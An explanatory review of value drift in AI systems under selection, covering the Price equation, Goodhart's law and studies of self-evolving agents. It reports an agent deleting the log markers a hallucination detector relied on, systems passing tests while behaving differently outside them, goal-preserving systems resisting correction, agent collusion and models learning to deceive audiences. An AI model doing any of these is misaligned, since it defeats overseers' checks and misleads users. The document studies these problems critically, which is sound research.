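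The behavioural selection model may fit evolution even better than it fits gradient descent. An evolutionary algorithm literally copies a trait that earns a high score, along with whatever else the candidate contains. If a deceptively aligned candidate appeared in the population, it would score well, and the algorithm would copy its hidden goal into the next generation.

The information bound applies to choosing parents, so it doesn't limit gradient descent, which chooses none. Gradient descent computes a slope for every weight, so it can adjust a network in much more detail from each example. But this detail still comes from the score, so it can't separate two goals that produce the same behaviour in every training case.

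Evolution may also favour different kinds of system depending on what it varies. A search that changes each weight directly can build up habits one at a time, but one that varies a compact set of instructions for growing a network, as evolution does with DNA, has to specify the whole network with much less information. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this favours planners, because a short procedure for working out what to do can replace a long list of habits. By the same reasoning, it favours simple proxies as goals.

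The reward-hacking result probably depends most on where the search begins. If evolution strategies rewarded a trained language model for cheating on tests, its behaviour could plausibly worsen in the same general way, since the model would contain the same human ideas about cheats. Sarkar and colleagues' proof that evolutionary updates approach gradient updates in very large networks is another reason to expect this, though it assumes small noise and does not directly address motives. A population evolved from random networks, without training on human text, could learn to exploit a faulty score, but it would have no concept of a cheat to shape the rest of its behaviour.

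## How values change over generations of selection

Value drift is a change over time or generations in the goals or behavioural dispositions of a system or population, away from those it began with or was meant to have. A population of AI systems can lose its original goals even if no individual system's goals change, because systems with other goals can leave more copies. Researchers who test language models often mean something narrower by drift. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift as "an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time", which is a change within one agent.

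To measure drift in a population, researchers have to choose a trait, score it the same way in every generation and compare the averages. The examples below score loyalty to the designer's purpose from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The result depends on the point of comparison. A population that rises from 0.3 to 0.6 has moved away from where it began but closer to what its designer wanted. An average can also hide a split, because a population of half-loyal systems has the same average as one where half the systems are fully loyal and the rest have no loyalty.

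### Causes of drift, and changes that only look like it

Suppose a company keeps a few dozen AI programming assistants. Every month it retires the ones that pass the fewest tests and copies the others, sometimes with changes. The company wants software that works and uses passing tests as a proxy. The assistants' values could drift for five reasons.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Selection for a proxy | Assistants that write code to fit the tests pass more of them and become more common. |
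| Neutral drift | Two kinds of assistant pass equally many tests, but only one asks before deleting files. By luck, the other kind takes over. |
| Biased copying or self-modification | Each assistant writes its successor's instructions and tends to leave out the warnings. |
| A changed environment | The assistants move to a project with poor tests, where cheating starts to pay. |
| A changed selector | A new manager copies the fastest assistants instead of the most accurate. |

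Neutral drift can change a population's values even when the fitness score has no flaws. If all variants have the same fitness and no new ones appear, the descendants of one variant eventually replace all the others, and each variant's chance of taking over equals its starting share. Careless assistants that make up a tenth of such a population therefore have a one in ten chance of taking over. One variant takes over sooner in a small population.

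A change in the environment or selector usually acts by changing which variants have the advantage. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* describes evolution as a process that favours certain traits at one time and may shift at random to favouring others. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection currently favours a trait, and there is no fixed long-run target that a population approaches. A new environment can also change the systems directly. For example, a self-evolving agent that keeps a memory of its work may pick up new habits from a new project, whether or not anyone copies it.

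Some changes are called value drift even though the system's values stay the same. When the maze agent that wants red things walks past a blue door, it has the same goal and disposition as in training, but the goal now has different consequences. The human taste for sugar has likewise stayed the same while its consequences have changed. A system's values also stay the same when it is deceptively aligned and stops behaving well, when an upgrade lets it pursue an old goal more effectively, or when its designer starts to want something else.

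These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Copying a system more accurately would stop biased copying, but it would not fix a goal that was already wrong.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that separates change due to selection from change due to imperfect copying. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

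change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the trait, loyalty. The relative fitness w is the number of copies a system leaves divided by the average number, so w always averages 1. Δz is the difference between a system's loyalty and the average loyalty of its copies. E is the average over all parents. Cov, the covariance, is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. It is positive if loyal systems leave more copies than others and negative if they leave fewer.

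Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission. Selection for a proxy affects the first term, and biased copying affects the second. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) calls the two terms natural selection and environmental change, but a changed environment can affect either term, since it can alter which systems leave copies or what those copies are like.

In a hypothetical population, three types of system are equally common. The disloyal ones have a modest advantage, perhaps because they spend no effort on anything that doesn't affect their score.

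| Type | Loyalty (z) | Fitness | Relative fitness (w) | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 1 | 1.0 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Half-loyal | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Disloyal | 0 | 1.2 | 1.091 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.000 | 0.470 |

The covariance is 0.470 − (1 × 0.5), or −0.030. If every copy is exactly as loyal as its parent, Δz is zero and so is the second term, so average loyalty falls from 0.500 to 0.470 in one generation.

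This fall is small, but the advantage compounds. After twenty generations, each original disloyal system has about 38 (1.2^20) descendants for every descendant of an original loyal system. The disloyal type makes up 83% of the population and the loyal type 2%. If the loyal type has a fitness of 1.2 and the disloyal type 1.0, the same process raises loyalty instead.

| Generation | Average loyalty, disloyal type fittest | Average loyalty, loyal type fittest |
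|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.470 | 0.530 |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.646 |
| 10 | 0.235 | 0.765 |
| 20 | 0.095 | 0.905 |

Selection can erode or preserve a system's values, depending on whether loyalty helps or harms the system's chances of being copied.

Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by a slope, which is the change in relative fitness per unit of the trait. In the first example the variance is 0.167 and the slope is −0.182, which again gives −0.030. A developer could therefore slow the loss either by reducing how much loyalty lowers fitness or by keeping the systems more alike in loyalty. If all of them are equally loyal, selection cannot change their average loyalty, however large the fitness penalty for it.

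The second term can outweigh the first. Suppose the loyal type is the fittest, but every copy loses a tenth of its parent's loyalty. Selection raises average loyalty by 0.030, from 0.500 to 0.530, and copying then lowers it by a tenth of that, or 0.053. Average loyalty falls to 0.477 even though selection favours it.

If w counts the copies that systems actually left, the selection term includes the effects of chance. Suppose two loyal and two disloyal systems would each leave one copy on average, but the disloyal pair happens to leave three of the four copies. Average loyalty drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Biologists who want to exclude luck use the expected number of copies instead. All four systems then have a relative fitness of 1, so the covariance is zero and the drop counts as neutral drift.

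The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything by itself. Gardner mentions critics who compare it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the opposition. He replies that someone learning the game needs to know exactly this, and that the equation likewise defines selection without specifying how much of it will occur. The figures for twenty generations above are a forecast only because they assume constant fitness values and perfect copying, neither of which is guaranteed in real populations.

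The equation also applies to training a single model. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a language model's possible answers as the population. Reinforcement learning changes the answers' probabilities, and the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one takes the place of fitness. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included somebody's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

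When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When the suggestions were right 25% of the time or less, the models ended up ignoring them. With four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, so following it would not have earned extra reward. Soubki and colleagues added up the covariances step by step, and the total was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

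They call this "trait hitchhiking" because a trait the reward does not measure increases along with one it does. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. The comparison fits their simpler simulation better, where the trait had no effect on reward and increased only because better answers happened to have it. In the arithmetic task, following a mostly correct suggestion was itself a way to earn reward.

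### Goodhart's law in a population

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The simplest reason is statistical. Suppose a test score has a correlation of 0.8 with what the designer wants, and both are normally distributed. Systems that score three standard deviations above the mean will average only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in what the designer wants. This gap grows as the score rises.

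Selection over generations also makes the measure worse. The correlation between score and purpose is only 0.63 among systems that score above average, and about 0.38 among the top 1%. Choosing high scorers removes much of the variation that the test can detect but leaves most of the variation it misses. If these systems become the parents of the next generation and are copied accurately, the test will separate good systems from bad ones less well than before. Mutation then adds new ways to score well, and nothing ensures that they serve the purpose as well as the old ones did.

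### Eicher's simulation of beliefs under test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this process in a population of simulated models. Each model is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers. Its alignment signal is what it contributes to the model's score on a test of good behaviour, and its true value is what it contributes to the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

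Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score on that question is the average of those beliefs' signals, weighted by how strongly the question activates each one. The model's overall score, F, is the average over all the questions. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection. If one model scores 0.5 and another 0.4, the first is about 1.1 times as likely to be chosen when β is 1, and 4.5 times as likely when β is 15. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the signal.

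That correlation, written ρ, describes how well the test tracks what matters. In the simplest version, both numbers come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the share of beliefs that are deceptive before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

If ρ is 0, the signal is unrelated to the true value and a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive. The share falls to 0.17 at a ρ of 0.5 and to about 0.10 at 0.8, and reaches zero only when the correlation is perfect. But half of all beliefs have a negative signal and tend to disappear, and about one in five of the rest is deceptive at a ρ of 0.8.

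Eicher ran each setting 50 times. With ρ at 0, the deceptive share rose from 0.25 to an average of 0.347, and the average true value was −0.028. With ρ at 1, there were no deceptive beliefs, and the true value reached 0.398. Test scores ended between about 0.39 and 0.43 at every setting of ρ, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have told the good populations from the poor ones.

The strength of selection made little difference to the final outcome. Across all settings of β, the final deceptive share stayed between 0.190 and 0.214, although strong selection reached that range almost at once. Because every child was an exact copy of its parent, selection could only favor some of the starting sets of beliefs over others, and weak selection eventually produced much the same result as strong selection. When Eicher varied β and ρ together, stronger selection went with slightly lower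 true value if ρ was below 0.6.

A second version drew the beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs centred on a true value of 0.7 and a signal of 0.7, neutral beliefs on 0.1 and 0.2, and deceptive beliefs on −0.7 and 0.7. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population, a result Eicher calls troubling. When it supplied half, they made up 55%.

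The 10% and 32% figures measure different things. The 10% counts the beliefs that came from one cluster, while the 32% counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative true value, including many from the neutral cluster, whose centre is close to zero. If each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.5 in both signal and true value, and the other two clusters split the remaining 90% equally, about 24% of beliefs would have been deceptive before selection began. The share would then have risen by about 8 percentage points rather than 22.

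Mutation let children exchange some of their beliefs for random ones from the whole pool, which gave selection new material in every generation. At a β of 15, the average test score rose from 0.698 without mutation to 0.962 with it, but true value did not improve to match. In the runs with mutation, true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083. This is Goodhart's law at the level of a population, since true value is what the test was meant to measure.

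Eicher then tried several remedies. Letting the evaluators improve, so that ρ rose over time, lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the test scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and reduced true value. Combining better evaluators, changing questions and mutation worked best, lowering the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value by 0.122, with no detectable effect on the test scores. Eicher concludes that this combination also improved the scores, but the paper's results do not support that.

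The experiment did not test the remedies in pairs, so it does not show whether all three are necessary. It also assumed that the evaluators would improve, whereas a real developer would have to find out how to improve them.

The simulation contains no actual AI system. Its models hold a fixed number of beliefs that do not affect one another, and the value of each belief is mostly fixed from the start. All the evaluators have the same standards, and a harmful belief affects a model's chance of being selected only through the test. In practice, people might withdraw a model after it caused serious damage, which would be selection on true value. On the other hand, Eicher's models can't recognise the test and behave differently during it. The results show that a population can accumulate harmful traits while its scores stay the same or rise, but they don't provide an estimate of how fast this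 would happen in real systems.

### Systems that design their successors

Eicher's mutations are random, but an AI system that designs its own successor would make deliberate, possibly large changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this situation. Each program proposes successors with probabilities that depend only on the program itself. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people choose to give its descendants. People control the first term of the Price equation through these choices, but the second term depends on what the programs propose.

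In ordinary biology without mutation, the average fitness of a population can never fall. Harris shows that it can fall when systems redesign themselves. If each program can generate only one successor design, and that design is always worse than the program itself, fitness can fall to zero whatever people choose. People can refuse to run a bad design, but they can choose only among the designs that programs have generated.

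A different form of the guarantee holds if programs can preserve themselves. Suppose every program has at least some fixed chance of proposing a locked copy, which performs exactly as well as its parent and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest level that any line of descent can reach. The locked copies keep each good design available even if most of its other successors fail.

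But this only makes the population fitter, not necessarily more loyal. Harris considers a case in which people judge which programs reproduce, and programs gain fitness both from real ability and from fooling the judges. Suppose ability adds up to 10 points and deception up to 3, so that only a program with both can reach the maximum fitness of 13. If honest programs with a fitness of 10 and deceptive ones with 13 start in equal numbers and produce exact copies in proportion to their fitness, the deceptive ones outnumber the honest ones by about 190 to 1 after twenty generations.

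This result depends on Harris's assumptions that deception only raises fitness, that it doesn't reduce ability, and that programs inherit deception and ability separately. If evaluators caught enough deceptive programs and refused to copy them, deception would lower fitness and selection would remove it. The model also leaves out communication between programs, and its programs can't change how they design successors in response to what people do.

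### Whether capable systems would protect their goals

A system that plans has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because almost any change would be a mistake by the standard of its present goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves and to express their goals as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In a talk on that paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained why they would then protect this function. If a mutation or a malicious suggestion turned an agent that loves books into one that burns them, its future actions would work against what it now values.

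If this is right, drift might stop once systems become capable enough to understand how they are changing. They would check each modification and reject any that altered their values.

Omohundro lists three exceptions to this argument. The one he finds most interesting is that a system in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its goals and reveal this to others, because a credible threat could deter attacks. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a system may accept a change to its goals if the alternative is worse. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and one defeated in war might let the victor alter some of its goals in order to keep the rest. Poverty and defeat are ordinary results of competition, so these exceptions could be common where many systems compete for resources.

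The more basic problem is that protecting one's own goals stops only one kind of drift. Perfect goal preservation makes Δz zero in the Price equation, but Δz was already zero in the worked example. Every system there passed on its loyalty exactly, and average loyalty still fell to 0.095. A loyal system can keep its goals and still become rare, because keeping them doesn't affect how many copies its rivals leave. To protect the population's goals as well, it would have to control which other systems get copied or ensure that no disloyal ones exist.

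Competition can also work against goal preservation. Suppose a cautious system makes 5% fewer copies because it checks every successor. A careless variant that skips the checks and otherwise does equally well will outnumber it by 13 to 1 after 50 generations, if they start in equal numbers. But if more than 5% of the careless variant's copies are too damaged to leave descendants, the cautious system spreads instead. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". As Harris explains, a moderately fit type whose mutated offspring mostly still function can displace a fitter type whose offspring are easily ruined, and experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

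Careful copying gives a system an advantage because it avoids damage. A copy that works perfectly but has a different goal is a failure by the standards of the system that made it, but selection acts against it only if the new goal leads it to leave fewer copies. Selection can therefore favour careful copying of whatever keeps a system working while leaving other goals free to change.

To preserve its goals, a system must also know what they are and recognise them in a successor that may work quite differently. Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, thinks that agents who care about outcomes have a strong incentive to preserve their goals, but that this seems very difficult in a complex system. A comment under *Value drift threat models* suggests that in deep networks and other messy agents, this kind of stability probably protects only the most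 central goal, and perhaps not even that after a lot of learning. Because a kludge has separate aims, it may have no single goal to protect.

Omohundro's argument is therefore most convincing when a single system, or a group with the same goals, decides which systems receive computing power, can verify its successors and has no close competitors. The opposing argument is stronger when many separately controlled systems compete, their goals already differ, and protecting those goals takes substantial resources. The breeder setting, in which people choose which systems to copy, can favor either argument, because people can keep selecting for loyalty only if they can measure it.

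Goal preservation can also work against the designer, because a system that acquired the wrong goal early in a search would have as much reason to protect it as a system with the right one, including from people trying to correct it. Tomasik notes that a civilisation may also drift far from present human values before it starts preserving its goals.

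## Experiments in which selection led away from the intended behaviour

The examples of value drift so far, including Eicher's simulation, depend on fitness values that somebody chose. Experiments with working programs can show what happens when nobody has set the outcome in advance. Since about 1990 researchers have evolved self-copying programs and simulated creatures, and since 2025 they have tested language-model agents that learn from their own work.

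Not all of these experiments involve evolution. A single agent, with no population to control, can also change for the worse just by learning from experience.

### Programs that copied themselves

The ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) described a simulated computer called Tierra in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. He placed one 80-instruction program in its memory that only copied itself. Random errors altered some of the copies, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted mostly the oldest programs. Ray set no task and no score. This was an ecosystem setting, in which systems persist by their own success at being copied and no human chooses among them.

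Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. A parasite could not reproduce alone in memory, but it spread among hosts because a shorter program takes less time to copy. Later, some hosts evolved immunity to parasites, and other programs evolved to use a parasite's processor time to copy themselves. Ray wanted to watch evolution happen, so none of this went against his purpose. But it shows that selection can remove even the code for the original program's only function, copying itself, when a neighbour supplies that code.

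Charles Ofria, one of the creators of a similar system called Avida, was studying mutation and wanted to stop the organisms from getting faster at copying themselves. He ran each mutant alone in a test and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves in the test but to copy quickly in the main population. Making the test more like the ordinary environment helped but didn't stop the rise. Ofria succeeded only when he measured speeds in the population itself and compared each organism with its ancestors.

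Hubinger and colleagues' deceptively aligned system passes selection because it understands how its makers choose. The Avida organisms were short programs that understood nothing about Ofria, but selection had a similar result. Deleting the organisms that looked fast left the ones that were fast but looked slow. A developer who discards every AI system that misbehaves in a test applies the same kind of selection. How strongly this would favour systems that behave well only in tests depends on how many variants the developer tests and whether any of them happen to behave differently under test. Avida could test enormous numbers of organisms, while a developer of large models might compare a few dozen.

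### High scores without the intended result

The Avida story appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand accounts from dozens of researchers. Several of the accounts are about scores that candidates met in ways nobody intended:

- Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on how fast they moved. Some grew tall and rigid and simply fell over, which gave them a high speed for a moment. The remedy was to let each body settle before scoring began.
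- Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the equipment that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier, with a better score for gentler forces. Some controllers produced a force too large for the simulator to store, which it recorded as zero, so they got a perfect score.
- GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, was working on a sorting program. The score depended on whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

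Each of these searches had variation, inheritance and selection, and in each the fault was in the score. However, the accounts are anecdotes that researchers contributed because they were surprising. The collection does not include a count of the runs in which candidates behaved as intended, so it shows that selection can produce unintended behaviour but not how often it does. Some of its other accounts describe solutions that were better than the researchers had hoped for.

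The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing programming agent described earlier, produced a similar case, in which a language model made the changes. Language models sometimes claim to have run a tool, such as a set of tests, when they have only invented the results. Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to evolve agents without this fault. Their detector relied on markers in the agent's log to tell real tool use from invented results. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone. The detector could no longer find false claims, but the agent still had the fault.

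In this case, a written instruction was not enough protection when breaking it raised the score. This was one case in a small demonstration, and the main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the result doesn't show how often a newer model would do the same.

### Agents that learn from their own work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether self-evolving agents become less safe as they improve. They call it misevolution when an agent's changes to itself lead to undesirable or harmful results. Their experiments cover changes to an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task).

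To study changes to the weights, researchers compared published models before and after self-training. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from whether its answers were correct. The problems contained nothing openly harmful, yet every model they tested performed worse on safety benchmarks after training. In two models followed for 200 training steps, the decline was gradual. Some of the tested models were base models, which have not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so the result may not carry over to models with stronger safety training.

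In the memory experiment, a programming agent called SE-Agent, running on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on real software faults for three rounds and wrote down strategies. It was then asked to write malicious code.

| SE-Agent's response | Without memory | With its strategies |
|---|---|---|
| refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| wrote harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent with memory neither refused nor succeeded. The model's weights had not changed, so the difference came from the text of the strategies. But the comparison was with an empty memory, so it can't show whether the lessons themselves had this effect or whether any long text about programming would have had it too.

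A second memory experiment tested whether agents would repeat actions that had earned good ratings, even against a user's interests. Seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Many chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases, whereas none ever did without memories. The no-memory condition is a good control, but Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. The experiment shows how agents act on a misleading history, but not how often they would build up such a history on their own.

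They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, collected its own memories. It stayed safe for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. By round 60 its safe behaviour on the test questions had collapsed. The test had only ten questions, but the run shows how a single lucky success can change an agent that learns from it.

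The evidence on tools is weaker. Eight models each went through 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, but only GPT-4o reached 76%. In nearly half of the unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. The main results also lack a comparison with agents that started the second task afresh, which might have written equally insecure code. In a separate test, models failed to notice malicious code hidden in public software at least 92% of the time, which is a serious security problem but doesn't involve drift.

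The workflow experiment was the closest to evolution. A program called AFlow repeatedly altered a workflow for writing code and kept the versions that solved more problems. After 20 rounds, the best workflow refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, compared with 36.3% for the original, and the share of those requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and picked one, tending to favour the most detailed. This raises the score on programming problems, but when the request is for malware, it tends to select the most complete attack. Safety was not part of the score, so selection did not favour workflows that preserved it.

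### Learning agents and their unchanged twins

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, tested the newer models Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. They built a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each agent first worked through ordinary tasks and could change its operating rules, memory or tools. They then switched learning off and gave tasks with a safety risk to both the agent and a copy that had not been through any learning. Every task could be completed safely.

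Learning made the agents more useful. They completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the twins failed none. But a program had rewritten the tests to find cases where the learning agent failed and its twin did not, so both safety results, including the twins' zero, are products of that search.

A fairer comparison uses every version of the tests that the program tried, not just the ones it kept. Out of 3,435 attempts each, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and their twins 833 times (24%). Both failed on 591 attempts, only the learning agent failed on 514, and only the twin failed on 242. So when the outcomes differed, the learning agent was safer about a third of the time. Some of the differences in both directions must be due to chance, since the same agent can act differently on two tries. These figures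 probably still exaggerate the gap, because the program was rewriting the tests to expose learning agents.

The failures often began when an agent applied a sensible lesson too widely. An agent that had learned to gather all the relevant details for one task might include private details in a message to somebody who didn't need them. Another wrote a tool that made hiding sensitive information optional instead of automatic. Changes to tools led to failures in 56% of the final tests, compared with 39% for changes to rules and 37% for changes to memory. Failure rates also varied by model, with GPT 5.6 Luna failing 30% of the final tests and Kimi K2.5 failing 61%.

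*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar decline in simulated household and web tasks. Although all the agents' memories came from harmless work, the share of attacks that succeeded against them rose sharply at first and then stayed high. No model returned to its starting level, and safety kept falling in runs of more than 800 steps, so more experience of the same kind doesn't seem to correct the problem.

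### When rewards favour the trained behaviour and when they don't

If agents learn from whatever is rewarded, their environment should be able to make them better or worse. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found both effects in *Alignment Tipping Process*. They argue that an agent's behaviour can tip from following its training to following its recent rewards, and that the change then reinforces itself.

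In one experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either by direct reasoning, which cost 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, which cost 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so the tool was worth using on a hard problem if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The agents first worked on easy problems, where they rarely needed the tool, and their prompts included a record of the results. Then they tried hard ones. Two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B had extra training to use the tool, one from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) and the other by reinforcement learning (GRPO).

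| Model | Tool use on hard problems, with no history and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, with no history and after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2%, 24.8% | 54.8%, 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2%, 28.7% | 62.4%, 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3%, 17.2% | 59.2%, 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6%, 47.1% | 32.5%, 25.5% |

The extra training helped at first, but after five rounds both trained versions were less accurate than the untrained one. This is a clear case of lessons from easy problems harming performance on hard ones, though it is less clear that the agent's values changed. It developed a bad habit of skipping the calculator, but nothing suggests that it stopped aiming for the right answer. Its weights also hadn't changed, so deleting the history should restore the original behaviour.

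In another experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B played three rounds of a game in which each chose whether to collude. If enough colluded, each colluder's money grew by 20%, and if too few did, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. All the agents then saw what the others had done and how it had turned out. With a threshold of four colluders, the untrained model colluded 76.8% of the time. DPO training reduced this to 57.1%, and GRPO training to 35.7%.

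Whether collusion then spread depended on the threshold. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged the others, and collusion rose from round to round even among the trained agents. When it took six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often almost to zero by the last round. The same kind of learning therefore undid the training when the threshold was low and reinforced it when the threshold was high. Han and colleagues stress the rise in collusion, but the fall is equally good evidence about how feedback works.

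Training also helped agents keep to their roles in a bargaining game in which some had to push a number up and others had to push it down. Over six rounds, the plain Qwen3-4B model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that went against their assigned roles, while a version of Qwen3-4B trained with DPO kept violations low throughout. A violation could be as mild as proposing no change, which might be a reasonable compromise in real bargaining.

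### Models trained to win customers, voters and readers

All the rewards in those games came from rules the researchers wrote. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used an audience instead. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the versions the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

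They used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to look for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new items of each kind, and had people check GPT-4o's accuracy. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem. Of the two figures after training, the first is for the plain method and the second is for the other method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
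| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43, 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41, 2.60 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 30.01, 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45, 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97, 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41, 6.41 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69, 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24, 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97, 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64, 5.53 |

When the models competed for an audience, harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while disinformation in them fell by as much as 29%.

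Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% with the plain method, from about 9 pitches out of 1,024 to about 15. The paper's abstract also pairs results from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the run with that gain. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in harmful content.

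Another result counts against the claim that the models became more successful by being dishonest. Deception increased most, in relative terms, in Qwen's sales pitches, yet the share of customers they won rose by at most half a percentage point. Some of the increase in deception may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the audience's preferences. Training the same models on randomly chosen versions would help to separate the two. The audience's preferences do seem to resemble those of real people, at least for sales. In 925 comparisons, human participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original model's 56.2% of the time.

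### The claim that isolated AI societies must become unsafe

Experiments like these can't establish that drift is inevitable. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove something close to it, that no society of AI agents can simultaneously keep evolving, be completely isolated from human correction, and remain as safe as it was at the start.

The paper defines safety by an ideal distribution, π*, which gives the probability that each possible output would have if the agents fully respected human standards. Isolation means that, given the system's present state, its next state does not depend on π*. The agents generate text, perhaps filter it by their own standards, and train on the result. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then implies that the system's information about π* cannot increase.

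Wang and colleagues need two more conditions to conclude that the information must decrease. Some important safe behaviour must have become so rare that the system's own training samples often miss it, and any behaviour that goes unsampled must tend to become rarer still. If the agents train on 1,000 samples per round, they will miss a behaviour that makes up one output in 1,000 about 37% of the time, but one that makes up one output in 100 only about four times in 100,000. So the argument concerns rare behaviours, such as the right response to an unusual emergency. It also assumes that unsampled behaviours become rarer, which is most of what needs proving.

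The measure of distance from π* grows if agents become unsafe, but also if their outputs stay safe and become less varied. Agents that came to refuse every dangerous request in exactly the same words would count as drifting away from safety.

They suggest, among other remedies, regularly resetting the system to an earlier version that people have checked. If the system stored that version and restored it on a fixed schedule, it would receive no new information about human values, so it would still be isolated by their definition, but it could drift only so far between resets. The resets would limit how much it could evolve, but the example shows that the claim of impossibility is too strong. The secure part of the argument is that an isolated system can't learn anything new about what people want, which would matter in situations that its original training did not cover.

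The experiments followed agents based on Qwen3-8B through 20 rounds of closed self-training. Under a standard attack using 50 harmful requests, the average harmfulness of replies from agents trained by reinforcement learning rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Agents that only accumulated memories resisted the attacks better but lost accuracy faster on a test of truthfulness. The replies were already quite harmful at the start, and no matching group received human correction, so the experiments show a decline but not that isolation caused it.

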